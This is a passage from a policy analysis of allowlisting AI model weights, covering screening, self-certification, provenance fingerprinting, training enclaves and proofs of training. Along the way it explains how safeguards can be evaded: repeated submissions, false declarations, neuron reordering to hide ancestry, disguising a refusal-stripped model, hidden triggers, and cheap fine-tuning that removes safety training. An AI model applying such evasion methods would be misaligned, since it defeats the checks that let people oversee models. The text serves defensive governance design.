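Even if weights are speech, Mark and Scher expect courts to accept a licensing scheme as an "administrative" prior restraint. Courts look for clear standards, prompt decisions, judicial review and a burden of proof on the government. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the status of weights unclear but would build First Amendment protections into any licensing regime. Such safeguards are modeled on *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), which concerned a state board that had to approve films before cinemas could show them.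 The Supreme Court held that a censor must either license a film or go to court within a short, fixed period, that the court must decide promptly, and that the censor must prove the film is unprotected.

These safeguards would change the procedures described above. A classified benchmark fits poorly with clear standards because applicants can't know what they have to pass. The authority could publish the abilities it tests, the pass mark and some sample questions, while keeping the real questions secret, as examination boards do. Unlimited extensions are incompatible with prompt decisions. For judicial review, the authority would have to record reasons a judge can check, and developers would need their own right of appeal.

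The burden of proof is the hardest requirement to reconcile with an allowlist, because nobody can reliably rule out a dangerous ability. If the developer has to prove that a model is safe, doubtful models stay off the list. If the government has to prove that a model is dangerous, doubtful models go on the list, and it starts to work like a blocklist. A legislature might compromise by requiring the government to show only a reasonable suspicion of danger for large changes, but a court that treated weights as fully protected speech might not accept such a low standard.

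The authority would need new legislation in any case. Mark and Scher explain that, under the major questions doctrine, courts expect Congress to clearly authorise decisions this important. They also warn that agency rulemaking procedures may be too slow for AI. The authority might decide each application within a week but still need a year or more to change the test it applies. *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) concludes that recent rulings leave only a narrow path to federal regulation of open-weight models.

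The law on this is unsettled. MIRI's technical governance team, which published Mark and Scher's paper under its later title, *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, says the subject is outside its expertise and calls the analysis a starting point for future work.

### Approving future changes in advance

One way to reduce delay is to review a whole class of changes once. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does this for medical devices that contain AI through predetermined change control plans, which Congress wrote into law in December 2022. A manufacturer submits a plan with its application to sell the device. The plan describes the intended modifications, the method for making and testing each one, and their likely benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the device and the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes without a new application, as long as it follows the method and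 the results meet the agreed criteria.

For a 510(k), the most common type of application, the FDA aims to decide within 90 days. That doesn't include the time the manufacturer takes to answer questions, and the whole process typically takes four to five months. Once the plan is approved, the manufacturer can make changes within it without waiting for another FDA decision. If the first approval takes 140 days and a separate review of each update would take 30, the plan saves time from the fifth update onwards.

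The hospital could file such a plan for its adapter. The plan might specify the parent model, limit training compute, allow only the hospital's own records as data, and require the adapter to pass a refusal test and reach a minimum accuracy on a fixed set of patients' notes. Each month the hospital would retrain the adapter, run the tests and send the authority the new digest with the results. The authority's computer would check the results against the plan and sign the digest, so that chips would accept the update the same day.

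However, a medical device has a stated purpose, and its manufacturer can test whether it still serves it. General-purpose weights have no specific purpose to test against, and a plan to "improve reasoning" would cover almost any change. Plans therefore suit B much better than E. They also rely on the applicant to run the tests honestly. The FDA can partly ensure this by inspecting companies it knows by name, but a regulator could not inspect an anonymous uploader in the same way.

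### Automatic screening

Apple's notarisation of Mac software shows that a central authority can issue approvals quickly when no person has to review each submission. A developer who distributes a program outside Apple's store uploads it to Apple, whose system scans it for malicious content and checks its signatures. If the program passes, Apple issues a ticket for that exact version. A Mac checks for the ticket when the user first opens the program and, by default, blocks software that has none. Apple tells developers that most submissions take less than 5 minutes and 98 per cent take less than 15.

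An authority could screen weights in much the same way. The basic refusal test produces a million tokens, so a server that generates 2,000 tokens a second would take a little over eight minutes to run it, plus the time to load the model. At $4.40 a test, the lowest price quoted earlier, screening 2,500 checkpoints a day would cost about $11,000 a day, or $4 million a year. Loading the models and grading the replies would add to this, but the total would still be far less than the cost of human review.

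Apple's experience also shows that review can miss malware, which is its main weakness. In August 2020, security researchers found that Apple had notarised Shlayer, a common family of malicious Mac software. Apple withdrew its approval, but within days the attackers were distributing newly notarised versions. Scanning weights is harder than scanning programs because weights have no reliable equivalent of a known malicious instruction. The screen can only sample the model's behaviour, so it would miss a hidden trigger.

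A fast screen also gives attackers many attempts. If it misses a bad checkpoint with probability m and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of n versions passes is

1 − (1 − m)ⁿ

With m = 0.05, an attacker who submits 50 versions has a 92 per cent chance of getting at least one approved. The submissions wouldn't be fully independent, but the attacker could also learn from each rejection. The authority would have to verify identities so it could limit submissions per developer, and change the questions between attempts. A human review that takes 30 days also limits the number of attempts.

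### Cases A to F

The table assumes that each human review takes 30 days and that E and F need both a plan review and a review of the finished weights.

| Case | Wait under human review | Result of automatic screening |
|---|---|---|
| A, quantised copy | 30 days | Approval in minutes if its answers closely match the parent's |
| B, hospital's adapter | 30 days | Approval in minutes, but bad medical advice could go unnoticed |
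| C, merge | 30 days | Approval in minutes if it passes the same tests as its parents |
| D, refusals removed | Up to 30 days, then refusal | Refusal in minutes, unless a trigger hides the change |
| E, reinforcement learning | 60 days | Too shallow to reveal new dangerous abilities |
| F, new small model | 60 days | Useful as a first check only |

Human review is a poor use of time for A. Mark and Scher describe a better procedure from aviation, in which the FAA certifies an aircraft's design and then separately certifies the manufacturer to build duplicates of it. The authority could likewise approve a quantisation tool along with the parent and sign whatever the tool produces from that parent. This wouldn't work for C, because merging has no comparable guarantee that the result will behave like either parent.

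D shows why reviewing plans isn't enough. Both runs use the same parent and the same amount of compute, so D's maker could submit the hospital's plan word for word and then train on different data. A test of the finished weights would probably reveal the difference. The authority could skip that test if the parent had already passed a worst-case fine-tuning test.

Human review makes most sense for E and F. On 1,000 H100s, E takes about six days to train and F about two and a half, so a 60-day wait would be far longer than the training. But runs of this size are rare compared with the daily flow of adapters and conversions, and the delay is bearable for a model that may have untested abilities. The authority could shorten the wait by examining checkpoints during the run, as the draft agreement allows, so that reviewers already know the model when training ends.

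## Self-certification by the developer

Under self-certification, the developer submits a signed declaration with the checkpoint's digest. A computer, rather than a human reviewer, confirms that the form is complete and adds the digest to the allowlist, probably within seconds. The authority removes the checkpoint if a later audit finds that the declaration was false.

This would also solve the problem of case E's intermediate checkpoints. One signed declaration could cover the whole reinforcement-learning run, and the developer's software could submit each of the 1,000 digests as training produces it.

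A useful declaration would contain:

- the digests of the checkpoint and its parent
- the method, with the tools and settings used
- a summary of the training data, naming any models that wrote or scored it
- the compute used since the last ancestor that the authority reviewed
- the developer's test results
- the name and address of a person or company that is legally responsible.

The authority needs to know the parent model and the training compute so that it can apply its thresholds. It needs the names of teacher models because a dataset generated by a teacher can look harmless and still pass on that model's faults. It needs a responsible person so that it can penalise someone for a false declaration.

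### How American radio rules use declarations

The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) uses both prior approval and self-certification to regulate electronic devices that emit radio waves. It reserves certification, its strictest procedure, for devices with the greatest potential to cause harmful interference. Many others need only a supplier's declaration of conformity.

According to the FCC's *Approval Guide*, certification requires an accredited laboratory to test the device and an outside certification body to review the results, and the device is then listed in a public database. A supplier that uses a declaration must also have the device tested, but the laboratory needn't be accredited, and the supplier keeps the results instead of filing them.

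The manufacturer, assembler or importer makes the declaration and must be located in the United States. Under the federal regulations (eCFR, *Responsible party*), anyone who modifies a device without the original party's authority becomes responsible for it. Under the same rule, the hospital in case B, rather than the parent model's developer, would be responsible for the adapter.

The eCFR's *Equipment Authorization Procedures* says a supplier must keep records for two years, including the date and method of each test, any changes made so that the device would pass, and the signatures of the tester and a company official. The FCC can demand these records or a sample of the device, and can fine a company that doesn't respond within 21 days. The FCC can also revoke an authorisation because of a false statement. Companies that the government lists as national security risks can't use declarations.

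The same regulations contain a small precedent for an allowlist. Manufacturers must ensure that software-defined radios, whose transmissions depend on their software, load only approved software. If a manufacturer expects other people to modify the software that controls a radio's frequency or power, the radio needs certification. So the FCC doesn't accept declarations for the radios that most resemble an open-weight model.

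### What the FCC has found

The FCC decided in 1996 not to keep a register of declared devices, reasoning that filing test results would add no assurance if a competent laboratory had followed the proper procedures. The FCC's *Authorization of Radiofrequency Equipment* (2017) merged two older forms of self-approval, one of which had required an accredited laboratory, into the present declaration.

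In July 2026 the FCC's *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* concluded that the assumptions behind declarations "no longer hold". The agency had removed 28 entities from its authorisation system in a year for improper conduct or national security risks. The FCC doesn't say how many of them had made false declarations. It now proposes to give every declared device a number in a public register and to require online marketplaces to check the supplier's statement before a sale.

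An allowlist would avoid part of this problem because it is a register of every declared checkpoint. But the authority would still need independent audits. The FCC's *OET Seeks Comment on Revisions to Post-Market Surveillance Procedures* (2026) notes that when certification bodies recheck devices already on sale, most go back to the laboratory that first tested them. An auditor who reran a model's tests with the developer's own evaluator could easily repeat any mistake made in the first round.

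### When a false declaration pays

Suppose a developer gains G by making a false declaration. The authority audits a share a of declarations, an audit exposes a false one with probability s, and the penalty is F. Lying doesn't pay if

a × s × F > G

At the current rate of about 2,500 uploads a day, auditing 1 per cent means 25 audits a day, which would cost $91 million a year at $10,000 each. Even if an audit always exposes a lie, the chance of catching one (a) is only 0.01, so the penalty must be more than 100 times the gain to deter lying. If audits expose half of the lies, the penalty must be more than 200 times the gain. PolicyRisk's *FCC Locks Down Telecom Testing with Secret Reporting* mentions 5 per cent as a possible sampling rate for certified radio devices. At that rate, with perfect audits, the penalty must be more than 20 times the gain.

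If the hospital saved $1,000 by skipping a test and had a 1 per cent chance of being audited, a fine of just over $100,000 would be enough to deter it. A hospital could pay that, and would also want to protect its reputation. If E's developer gained $10 million by reaching the market early, the fine would have to exceed $1 billion, which could be more than the company is worth.

No penalty can take more than the developer has to lose. For an anonymous uploader, that may be only an account, which takes minutes to replace. Even auditing every declaration wouldn't deter this person, because almost any gain from a false declaration would outweigh losing the account. A foreign developer may have plenty of money but keep it where the authority can't seize it. If the authority audits 1 per cent of declarations and can collect only one fine in ten, the fine must be 1,000 times the gain, rather than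 100 times, to deter a false declaration.

The authority could require a responsible party in its own country, as the FCC does. Anyone who wanted to run a foreign or anonymous model would then need a local sponsor willing to sign for it. This would keep out many harmless models, since few people would accept liability for a stranger's work. Shell companies with no assets could also act as sponsors. A deposit would fix that, but if the authority audited 1 per cent of certifications, the deposit would have to be 100 times the possible gain from a false one, which small developers couldn't afford.

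Cheap automatic tests on every checkpoint would help more. If they exposed half of all false declarations, a penalty just over twice the gain from lying would deter a developer who could pay it. The authority would run the same automatic screen described earlier, but after listing the checkpoint. Someone could use the model during even a short delay between listing and testing. If D's maker had 21 days to produce records, it could use D for all of that time unless the authority suspended the digest.

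Random audits are more useful for measuring how common false declarations are. The authority would make 9,125 audits a year. If it found no false declarations, and its audits could reliably detect them, it could be 95 per cent confident that the true rate was below about 3/9,125, or 0.03 per cent. That would still allow for up to about 300 false declarations among a year's 912,500 models.

### How reliable declarations are now

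Developers on Hugging Face already describe their models' parents, data and licences, which gives some idea of what an authority would receive. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* examined 1.86 million models and 320,065 links between parent and child models. In 15 per cent of these links, the child had a different licence from its parent, usually a less restrictive one. Google's Gemma licence, for example, requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include the licence and its restrictions on use. When the licence changed, it most often became Apache 2.0 or MIT, which have no such restrictions.

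The same study found that only 67 per cent of all models had a model card, the page that describes a model and its uses. A child's card was on average about half as long as its parent's, and about 30 per cent of derivatives had cards with automatically generated text. Training software can record which parent it loaded and how long it ran, so it might fill in those parts of a declaration more reliably than a person would.

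Developers often do not name a model's parent or its training data. Bin Adil and Aamir (2026), in *modelDNA*, cite a finding that more than 60 per cent of models on Hugging Face name no parent. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust the Label*, report that only 7.1 per cent list their training datasets in the site's metadata. They traced 232,270 chains from a dataset through a model to an application, and 62 per cent included at least one item with no declared licence. Permissive licences survived from dataset to application in 95 per cent of cases, but every kind of licence with stronger obligations survived in less than 7 per cent.

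Some of this is probably carelessness. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) found that 95.8 per cent of models with a permissive label lacked the licence text that the licence requires. Only 3.2 per cent had both the text and a copyright notice, compared with 74.2 per cent of software applications on GitHub. Unlike model developers, software developers have had decades to build habits and tools for including both.

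Hugging Face makes most of these fields optional, and mistakes rarely have consequences. Developers would take more care if a false answer could lead to a fine or the model's removal. Still, an authority should expect many wrong declarations from people who don't mean to deceive it, and its auditors would have to separate those from the dangerous ones.

### Checking the declared parent

A model's weights contain traces of its ancestry, so the authority can check the declared parent without trusting the developer. The tool built by Bin Adil and Aamir reads 100 to 300 megabytes of a model that may take up 15 gigabytes. It compares weights sampled from the same positions in models of the same shape, along with statistics such as how widely the weights vary in each layer. In a trial with eight candidate parents, the tool identified the correct parent for all 13 derivatives and made no false matches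 in 107 comparisons with unrelated models.

The scan takes about two minutes on a laptop, so four ordinary computers could check 2,500 models a day. The trial produced no errors in 107 comparisons, but a sample that small is compatible with a true error rate of up to 2.8 per cent. That would mean about 70 false matches a day if the authority made one such comparison for each upload. A mismatch should therefore lead to an audit, not automatic removal.

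The tool can also work out the recipe of a merge. If x₁, x₂ and so on are the numbers sampled from the parents, and y those from the merge, then

y ≈ α₁x₁ + α₂x₂ + …, where the shares α add up to 1

and the tool finds the shares that fit best. For Monarch-7B, a merge of three models with published shares of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, it recovered 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. It needs a list of possible parents to do this, and an incomplete list gives misleading shares.

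A developer can hide a model's parent from simple comparisons by reordering the model's neurons. In *Training Leaves Traces* (2026), reordering removed about 95 per cent of the signal from a direct comparison of weights in four model families, but had practically no effect on the study's own measure. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) reports that pruning, which removes parts of a network, also eliminated almost all the similarity detected by one older weight-based measure. The measure the paper proposes stayed close to 1, its value for a perfect match, for all the fine-tuned models tested. But Bin Adil and Aamir warn that published attacks have beaten fingerprints previously thought robust.

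All of these tests need access to the weights, and a digest reveals nothing about them. The hospital would therefore have to let the authority sample its adapter, even if it otherwise kept the file private. If a developer only offers access to a model over the internet, the authority must rely on the model's outputs. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, send random prompts to a model and a suspected parent and count how often both choose the same next token. They then check whether the two agree more often than the model does with unrelated models. In tests on more than 600 models, 90 to 95 per cent of the matches they reported were correct, and they found 80 to 90 per cent of the true matches. Their method assumes that the developer isn't trying to hide the parent.

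Heavier training can defeat output tests even when no one is trying to deceive. In *Fingerprints Run in the Family*, Chen, Tan and colleagues (2026) tried to trace image generators to their base models using small sets of generated images. They identified the right base model in 551 of 576 sets from lightly modified models and merges, but in only 1 of 360 sets from heavily retrained models.

Ancestry tests also leave most of the declaration unchecked, including how much compute the developer used and what was in the data. Weight-based tests can't detect distillation, since it copies no weights. Training records signed by hardware could fill some of these gaps.

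### Publishing the weights instead

One variant replaces the authority's audits with public scrutiny. Under Verified Open Weights, a 2026 proposal by andrekramermsc, chips would run or train a model only if its owner had published the weights or the changes to them. Further training would also need the agreement of several parties, for example three. The proposal aims to avoid relying on companies' promises or on a central licensing body, which could misuse its control.

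Public scrutiny has exposed false claims before. Bin Adil and Aamir recount how users compared the weights of Reflection-70B, which its makers had marketed as a breakthrough, and showed that the claims were wrong. In another case, people found that Llama3-V had largely copied an existing model. But these investigations depended on people with the right skills choosing to examine a prominent model, and volunteers are unlikely to do this for thousands of obscure uploads a day.

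Publication also lets a dangerous model spread. If the public finds that a listed checkpoint can help with a serious crime, the authority can remove its digest, but people may already have downloaded the weights and could still run them on chips outside the scheme. D's maker would probably be happy to publish. The hospital might refuse, because its adapter learned from patients' records and models can memorise parts of their training data. The rule could therefore admit D and exclude B.

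The use of published weights is also harder to monitor. *What If We Enforced AI Model Safety At the Level Of GPUs?* points out that a company can screen requests and watch for suspicious activity across conversations only if it controls the server. A reader of the Verified Open Weights proposal raised the same objection. Attackers in one cyber-espionage campaign split their work into innocent-looking tasks, and Anthropic noticed the pattern only by looking across many sessions.

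In reply, andrekramermsc suggested starting with a check that a running model is the published one. The proposal could also include other safeguards, and public access needn't mean equal access. Under a restricted version, developers might deposit their weights with several independent testers. That would protect the hospital's records without giving D to everyone, but it would bring back the trusted institutions that the proposal was meant to avoid.

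### Cases A to F

The authority can check a declaration for A, the quantised copy, if the developer names the exact tool, version and settings. An auditor can then compress the approved parent again and compare digests. A fingerprint alone wouldn't be enough, because Bin Adil and Aamir's tool can't reliably distinguish a 4-bit copy from a lightly fine-tuned model. If the authority relied only on a fingerprint, D's maker could compress D to 4 bits and declare it an ordinary copy of the parent.

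An auditor could also repeat the merge in case C, but confirming the recipe wouldn't show that the merged model is safe. Under the eCFR's *Compliance information*, a supplier can sometimes declare a product assembled from authorised modules compliant without testing it again. That would be a bad rule for merges, so C's developer should still have to test the merged model.

B is the best candidate for self-certification. The hospital has a known address, assets and a reputation to protect, and it could use a corrected adapter as soon as it finished its own tests. But D's maker could copy the hospital's declaration as easily as its training plan. An ancestry test would only confirm the declared parent, so it would take a test of behaviour to show that the declaration was false. If the maker is anonymous, the authority can remove D but can't deter the next copy.

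A rule modelled on the FCC's would require prior review for E and F. The MIRI draft bans E but would require only the inspectors' approval for a new model of the same size, so E's developer would have a reason to lie about its parent. An ancestry test would probably expose the lie. F has no parent, so its developer could pass the same test while leaving out the name of a powerful model that had written all of F's training text.

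## Certified training enclaves

Under this route, the authority examines and approves a training program once, instead of approving each finished model. Hardware that runs the program unaltered then signs whatever weights it produces, and this signature replaces the developer's declaration.

The authority's computer can add a digest to the list as soon as it receives the signed certificate. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) describes a version without this central step, in which chips would run a large model only if it had a receipt showing that it had passed certain evaluations. The authority would then need a list of withdrawn certificates to block a model later.

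### One run from start to signature

Suppose the authority has approved a program for training adapters on clinical notes, and the hospital in case B rents a suitable machine.

1. The machine starts the program in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a chip that isolates the program from the machine's operator. The hardware then sends the authority an attestation report on the program and its settings, with a fresh nonce so that nobody can reuse an old report.
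2. The program hashes the parent's weights, confirms that the digest is on the allowlist, and looks up how much compute has gone into the parent since the last review.
3. The hospital loads its 10 million tokens of notes, about 40 megabytes of text. The program hashes them and records the root digest, which commits the hospital to this data without revealing any of it.
4. The program trains the adapter and counts the operations. It stops if the count reaches the cap, say 10¹⁹ FLOP. The hospital needs about 10¹⁸.
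5. The program runs fixed tests, here the refusal test with a thousand requests and a check of accuracy on sample notes.
6. If the adapter passes, the enclave releases it with a signed certificate that lists its digest, the parent, the data commitment, the compute and the test results. If it fails, the enclave keeps it encrypted. The hospital can correct its data and try again, but can't take the failed version away.

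*Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), a proposal for a public trust that would supply training data, shows why the program must check the parent model. A developer could train a model on private data and then on the declared data. The record of the second stage would be accurate, but it would leave out the first.

Training takes about an hour on one H100. The protected mode might add 13 per cent, or 8 minutes, and the refusal test takes about 8 more. Allowing for start-up and loading, the hospital would get a listed adapter perhaps half an hour later than without an allowlist. At $4 an hour, the slower training costs about 50 cents, and the refusal test costs $4.40 at the price used earlier. The total of about $5 is more than the hospital spent on training, but small compared with a $10,000 evaluation or a 30-day wait. Reviewing the program could take months, though thousands of users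 could share the result.

### Chips built to enforce training rules

The most ambitious design for an enclave is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. Petrie and colleagues would seal each AI chip and its memory in a tamper-proof case with a second, simpler processor. Everything that enters or leaves the AI chip would pass through this processor, which could read, encrypt or block it. Opening the case would wipe the secrets inside and permanently disable the chip. The processor's rules would be software, and it would accept new ones only if enough of the authorised parties had signed them.

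To count the compute behind a model, each processor attaches a receipt to the results it passes on. A single running total would count some work twice. Suppose one chip performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to a second chip, which performs 1,000 more and sends its own result back with a receipt for 3,000. If the first chip adds that 3,000 to its own 2,000, it gets 5,000, although the two chips performed only 3,000. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) avoids this by keeping a separate entry for each chip and changing it only when a higher figure arrives.

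Such receipts would give the authority an ancestry count that doesn't depend on developers' own figures. A developer would gain nothing by splitting one large run into eleven exempt ones, because the count would carry over with the weights from each run to the next.

Developers could still try to bring in the results of uncounted work by disguising them as training data. Petrie and Aarne suggest that an auditor vouch for the data, or that the hardware accept only data whose hash is several months old. With a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP per run and a three-month delay, a developer who kept restarting from disguised checkpoints would need at least 30 months to reach 10²⁷ FLOP.

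The delay would inconvenience the hospital, whose notes are new each month. Petrie and Aarne would let small amounts of data in immediately, but a harmful adapter can also be small. A rank-1 adapter, the kind that caused emergent misalignment, would be only about 16 kilobytes for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix. A fixed training program removes most of this risk because it treats everything it receives as text to learn from and never loads it as weights.

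FlexHEG is still a long way from use. In April 2026 *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* placed it among mechanisms that are technically plausible but need more research and development. Petrie and Aarne estimate that if a chipmaker started building these features into its chips, the new chips would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older ones in frontier development. Fitting a rule-enforcing network card to existing machines would be quicker, but an attacker could separate the card from the AI chip more easily.

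### Confidential computing on current chips

Cloud companies already sell a weaker kind of enclave under the name confidential computing. The hardware encrypts a program's memory and the links between chips so the machine's operator can't read or alter the work. It also attests to which software it loaded.

Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured how much confidential computing slows a single machine with eight B200 chips. They work for Confidential.ai, so they may have an interest in a low figure. They ran each job with the protection on and off and kept everything else the same. Protection slowed the training of two models, with about 41 and 43 billion parameters, by 10 to 13 per cent, entirely because the hardware had to encrypt the traffic between chips. It slowed the running of finished models by only 1 to 3 per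 cent with well-configured software, but by 30 to 40 per cent with some standard set-ups. Asad and Grunseid didn't test whether the protection was secure or measure attestation, start-up or traffic between machines.

The training overhead is probably higher than developers would like. Petrie and Aarne guess that a tolerable cost increase is 1 to 2 per cent ordinarily, 5 per cent if regulation requires it and 20 per cent with high-level support. The hospital would hardly notice an extra 50 cents, but for case E, the reinforcement-learning run, a 13 per cent overhead adds about $73,000 and most of a day.

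Software that issues training certificates is less mature than the chips. Mithril Security makes one such tool, AICert. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* warned in August 2025 that AICert was still under development and unfit for production use.

### Tests inside the enclave

The fifth step of the hospital's run depends on attested evaluation, in which the hardware certifies a test result. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes a method in which the model's provider and an auditor load the model, the test code and the questions into a trusted execution environment. The environment runs the test and signs the result, which goes into a public registry where users can check that the model answering them passed the test. The prototype ran typical audit benchmarks on Llama-3.1, an open model from Meta.

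An enclave can also protect both sides' secrets. Petrie and colleagues describe a test in which the auditor encrypts the questions, the developer encrypts the weights, and the test reveals only a pass or fail. The authority could keep its questions secret without holding the hospital's adapter. It would still have to limit the number of attempts, and a hidden trigger would be as hard to find as before.

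### Proofs of training

Another approach is to train on ordinary hardware and check afterwards that the declared steps produce the submitted weights. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposed this as a way to verify compliance with rules on large training runs. The settings, the random seed and the sequence of data almost completely determine the weights at any point in a run. A developer who has to account for a saved snapshot must therefore reveal the true training history or invent a false one that leads to the same weights. But the verifier can't simply repeat the whole run, partly because the developer is unlikely to hand over the data and weights.

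Later schemes repeat only a sample of the training run. In *SciCheck* (2026), the developer divides a run into segments and records the weights at the start and end of each, along with the data used in between. After each pass through the data, the developer hashes these records together and publishes the root digest. A random draw then picks the segments to check, so the developer can't know in advance which ones it could fake without being caught. The verifier repeats each chosen segment and compares the result with the recorded weights. Small rounding differences are normal, so the verifier measures the gap relative to how far the weights moved during the segment.

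*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) applied this idea to language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. Saving full checkpoints is slow for models of this size, so the system records a short fingerprint of the weights at every update and repeats a random 1 per cent of the updates in full. It computes the fingerprint by projecting each weight matrix onto a few fixed directions. Anyone who swaps in other weights between two updates must either change the fingerprint or alter many weights at once, which is easier to detect.

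When the researchers trained a 2-billion-parameter model on two GPUs, the system added at most 19 per cent to training time and 11 per cent to memory use. They also secretly added, removed and replaced training text. The checks caught nearly every case in which the amount of altered text was one that earlier research had found large enough to poison a model.

The result depends on how many updates the cheating affects. If a run contains k false updates and the verifier repeats each update with probability p, the chance of catching at least one is

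1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If 1 per cent of updates are checked at random (p = 0.01), the chance of catching at least one false update is 95 per cent when there are 300 but only about 10 per cent when there are 10. Liu and Sharma spread their changes evenly through the run, so there were many false updates to catch. Removing a model's refusals takes so little training that D's maker could fit it into a few updates and would probably escape a 1 per cent check.

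The verifier can repeat small runs in full. For the hospital's run, this would cost only about as much as the original training. A full repeat of E would cost another $560,000, so for large runs the verifier must either pay a high price or repeat only part of the run and accept a real chance of missing a short burst of undeclared training.

Some verification methods avoid repeating the training. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes a test of whether a developer trained on a given piece of text, which works because a model temporarily fits recent training text unusually well. Liu and Sharma found that such tests can't reliably detect undeclared data, which is what an authority would most want to find.

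A zero-knowledge proof would show mathematically that a training run followed the rules, without revealing the data or weights. Liu and Sharma cite a system that takes just under a second per update for a model with 10 million parameters. The parent model in case B has 2,200 times as many active parameters. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) develops such proofs for fine-tuning and accepts hardware attestation as a complement where proofs require too much computation or are incomplete.

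Liu and Sharma's system also depends on a trusted component. To make the system fast, they run a disguised program on the trainer's machine and assume that the trainer can't copy, alter or imitate the program. An enclave could run this program instead, but the verifier would then have to trust the enclave's hardware.

### Hosted fine-tuning

A company can fine-tune models for its customers without handing over the weights. A hospital, for example, would upload its notes and then use the finished adapter over the internet. The authority would inspect a few large companies instead of thousands of customers, and each company could watch for misuse and switch off an adapter immediately. Even if a customer removed a model's refusals, the altered model would stay on the company's servers.

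Several companies already sell this service and screen what customers do with it. When OpenAI opened GPT-3.5 Turbo to fine-tuning in August 2023, it said it would screen customers' training data with its moderation software and a checker based on GPT-4. Microsoft later added a check of the finished model to its Azure service, which holds simulated conversations with the model and blocks deployment if too many replies are harmful.

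Early screening was easy to defeat. In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) reports that Qi and colleagues undid GPT-3.5 Turbo's safety training through OpenAI's own service, with as few as ten examples, for less than $0.20. Gomes concludes that restricting the release of weights does not fix the underlying weakness. That is true of the training step, but a hosted model is still much easier to withdraw than a downloaded one.

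Customers can't see whether the company trained the model as agreed. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a way to check. The company trains at full speed on ordinary chips and records hashes of intermediate states. A trusted execution environment on a standard processor later recomputes parts of the run and compares the results. An authority could use the same evidence to check that the company had followed an approved recipe.

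The hospital would become dependent on an outside company. It would send patients' notes to that company, and the adapter would stop working if the company retired the parent model.

### What a certificate proves

If the hardware is sound, a certificate proves that a particular program turned a listed parent model and a committed dataset into the certified weights, within a stated amount of compute. It also proves how the weights scored on the attached tests. Under self-certification, the authority would have to take most of this on trust.

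The certificate doesn't prove that the data are harmless or that the model is safe. D's maker could copy the hospital's recipe as easily as its plan or declaration, and everything in the certificate would still be true. Reading the data wouldn't always reveal a problem, since innocent-looking text can pass on another model's faults.

Certificates are more useful when the parent model has already passed a worst-case fine-tuning test. The certificate shows that the new checkpoint was fine-tuned from that parent within the tested budget, so the authority doesn't need to know what the training data contained.

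### Whether the hardware deserves this trust

An attestation report covers only what its designers chose to measure. Gloria Z considers gaps in this coverage perhaps the most likely way for such systems to fail. If the measurement omits a setting that affects training, a developer can change that setting without changing the report or breaking any cryptography. Software can also change after the machine has reported its starting state. Designers can address both problems by measuring every relevant setting and removing any tool that could alter the system later. This is easier for an enclave with one fixed program than for a general-purpose server, but reviewers still have to find the mistakes in the program itself.

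The owner's physical access is harder to defend against. Confidential computing mainly protects against hostile software, but D's maker might own the machine and have months of unsupervised access to it. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists protection against well-resourced attackers, possibly including states, as an open problem.

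*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that verification needs hardware that reveals tampering, as in nuclear inspections, rather than hardware that nobody can break. This works well for large training runs, because anyone hiding one would have to tamper with many chips, and inspectors would need to find only a few. It works less well for adapters, because a single compromised chip could sign any number of dangerous ones. The authority could accept certificates only from machines in data centres it inspects, and repeat a random sample of runs on other machines. The hospital could rent an inspected machine by the hour, so the restriction would cost it little.

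The authority also has to trust the chipmakers. Gloria Z points out that anyone who controls a maker's keys could produce valid reports for any software, without having a chip. Requiring signatures from the makers of both the main processor and the GPU would make forgery harder, but Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are all American, which may not reassure other governments. A public log of certificates would make forgeries easier to spot. Open chip designs would let outsiders examine more of the hardware, though not what a factory produced.

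Any scheme that repeats part of the training risks exposing secret weights or data. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* notes that developers may hesitate to reveal their weights, and that a verifier has to decrypt them to do the check. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) uses a tree of hashes to limit how much data is exposed. The developer reveals only the data for the steps being checked, and the other hashes disclose nothing about the rest. Even a small sample of patients' notes may be too much to reveal, so the hospital's verifier should be a second enclave that reports only whether the results match.

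### Research and very large runs

A fixed recipe suits a hospital that wants to repeat last month's training on this month's notes, but a researcher testing new training methods would need approval for each new program. Petrie and Aarne discuss two ways to relax this restriction. Developers could work within a framework that offers a limited set of commands, which is easy to check but excludes anything its designers didn't foresee. Or they could declare each mathematical operation as the chip performs it, and the second processor would recompute a random sample. That would allow far more methods, but it needs significant research before it can be used.

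Petrie and colleagues would also exempt small groups of chips from most rules. This makes sense for frontier training, which needs thousands of chips. An allowlist couldn't exempt these small groups from certificates, because one chip is enough to make D.

Very large runs also generate too many records. Petrie and Aarne estimate that describing every operation would take 10 kilobytes per chip per second, or a gigabyte per second for 100,000 chips. A count of the operations would take only about 30 megabytes for a million chips. An enclave could therefore enforce a compute cap on a very large run long before it could check every operation.

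A developer might try to avoid the cap by training parts of a model separately. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each input to a few of its many specialised parts. These parts communicate so little that the hardware might record them as several small models. An allowlist gives some protection against this, because the assembled model has a new digest and would need its own certificate, with the receipts for all its parts.

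### Cases A to F

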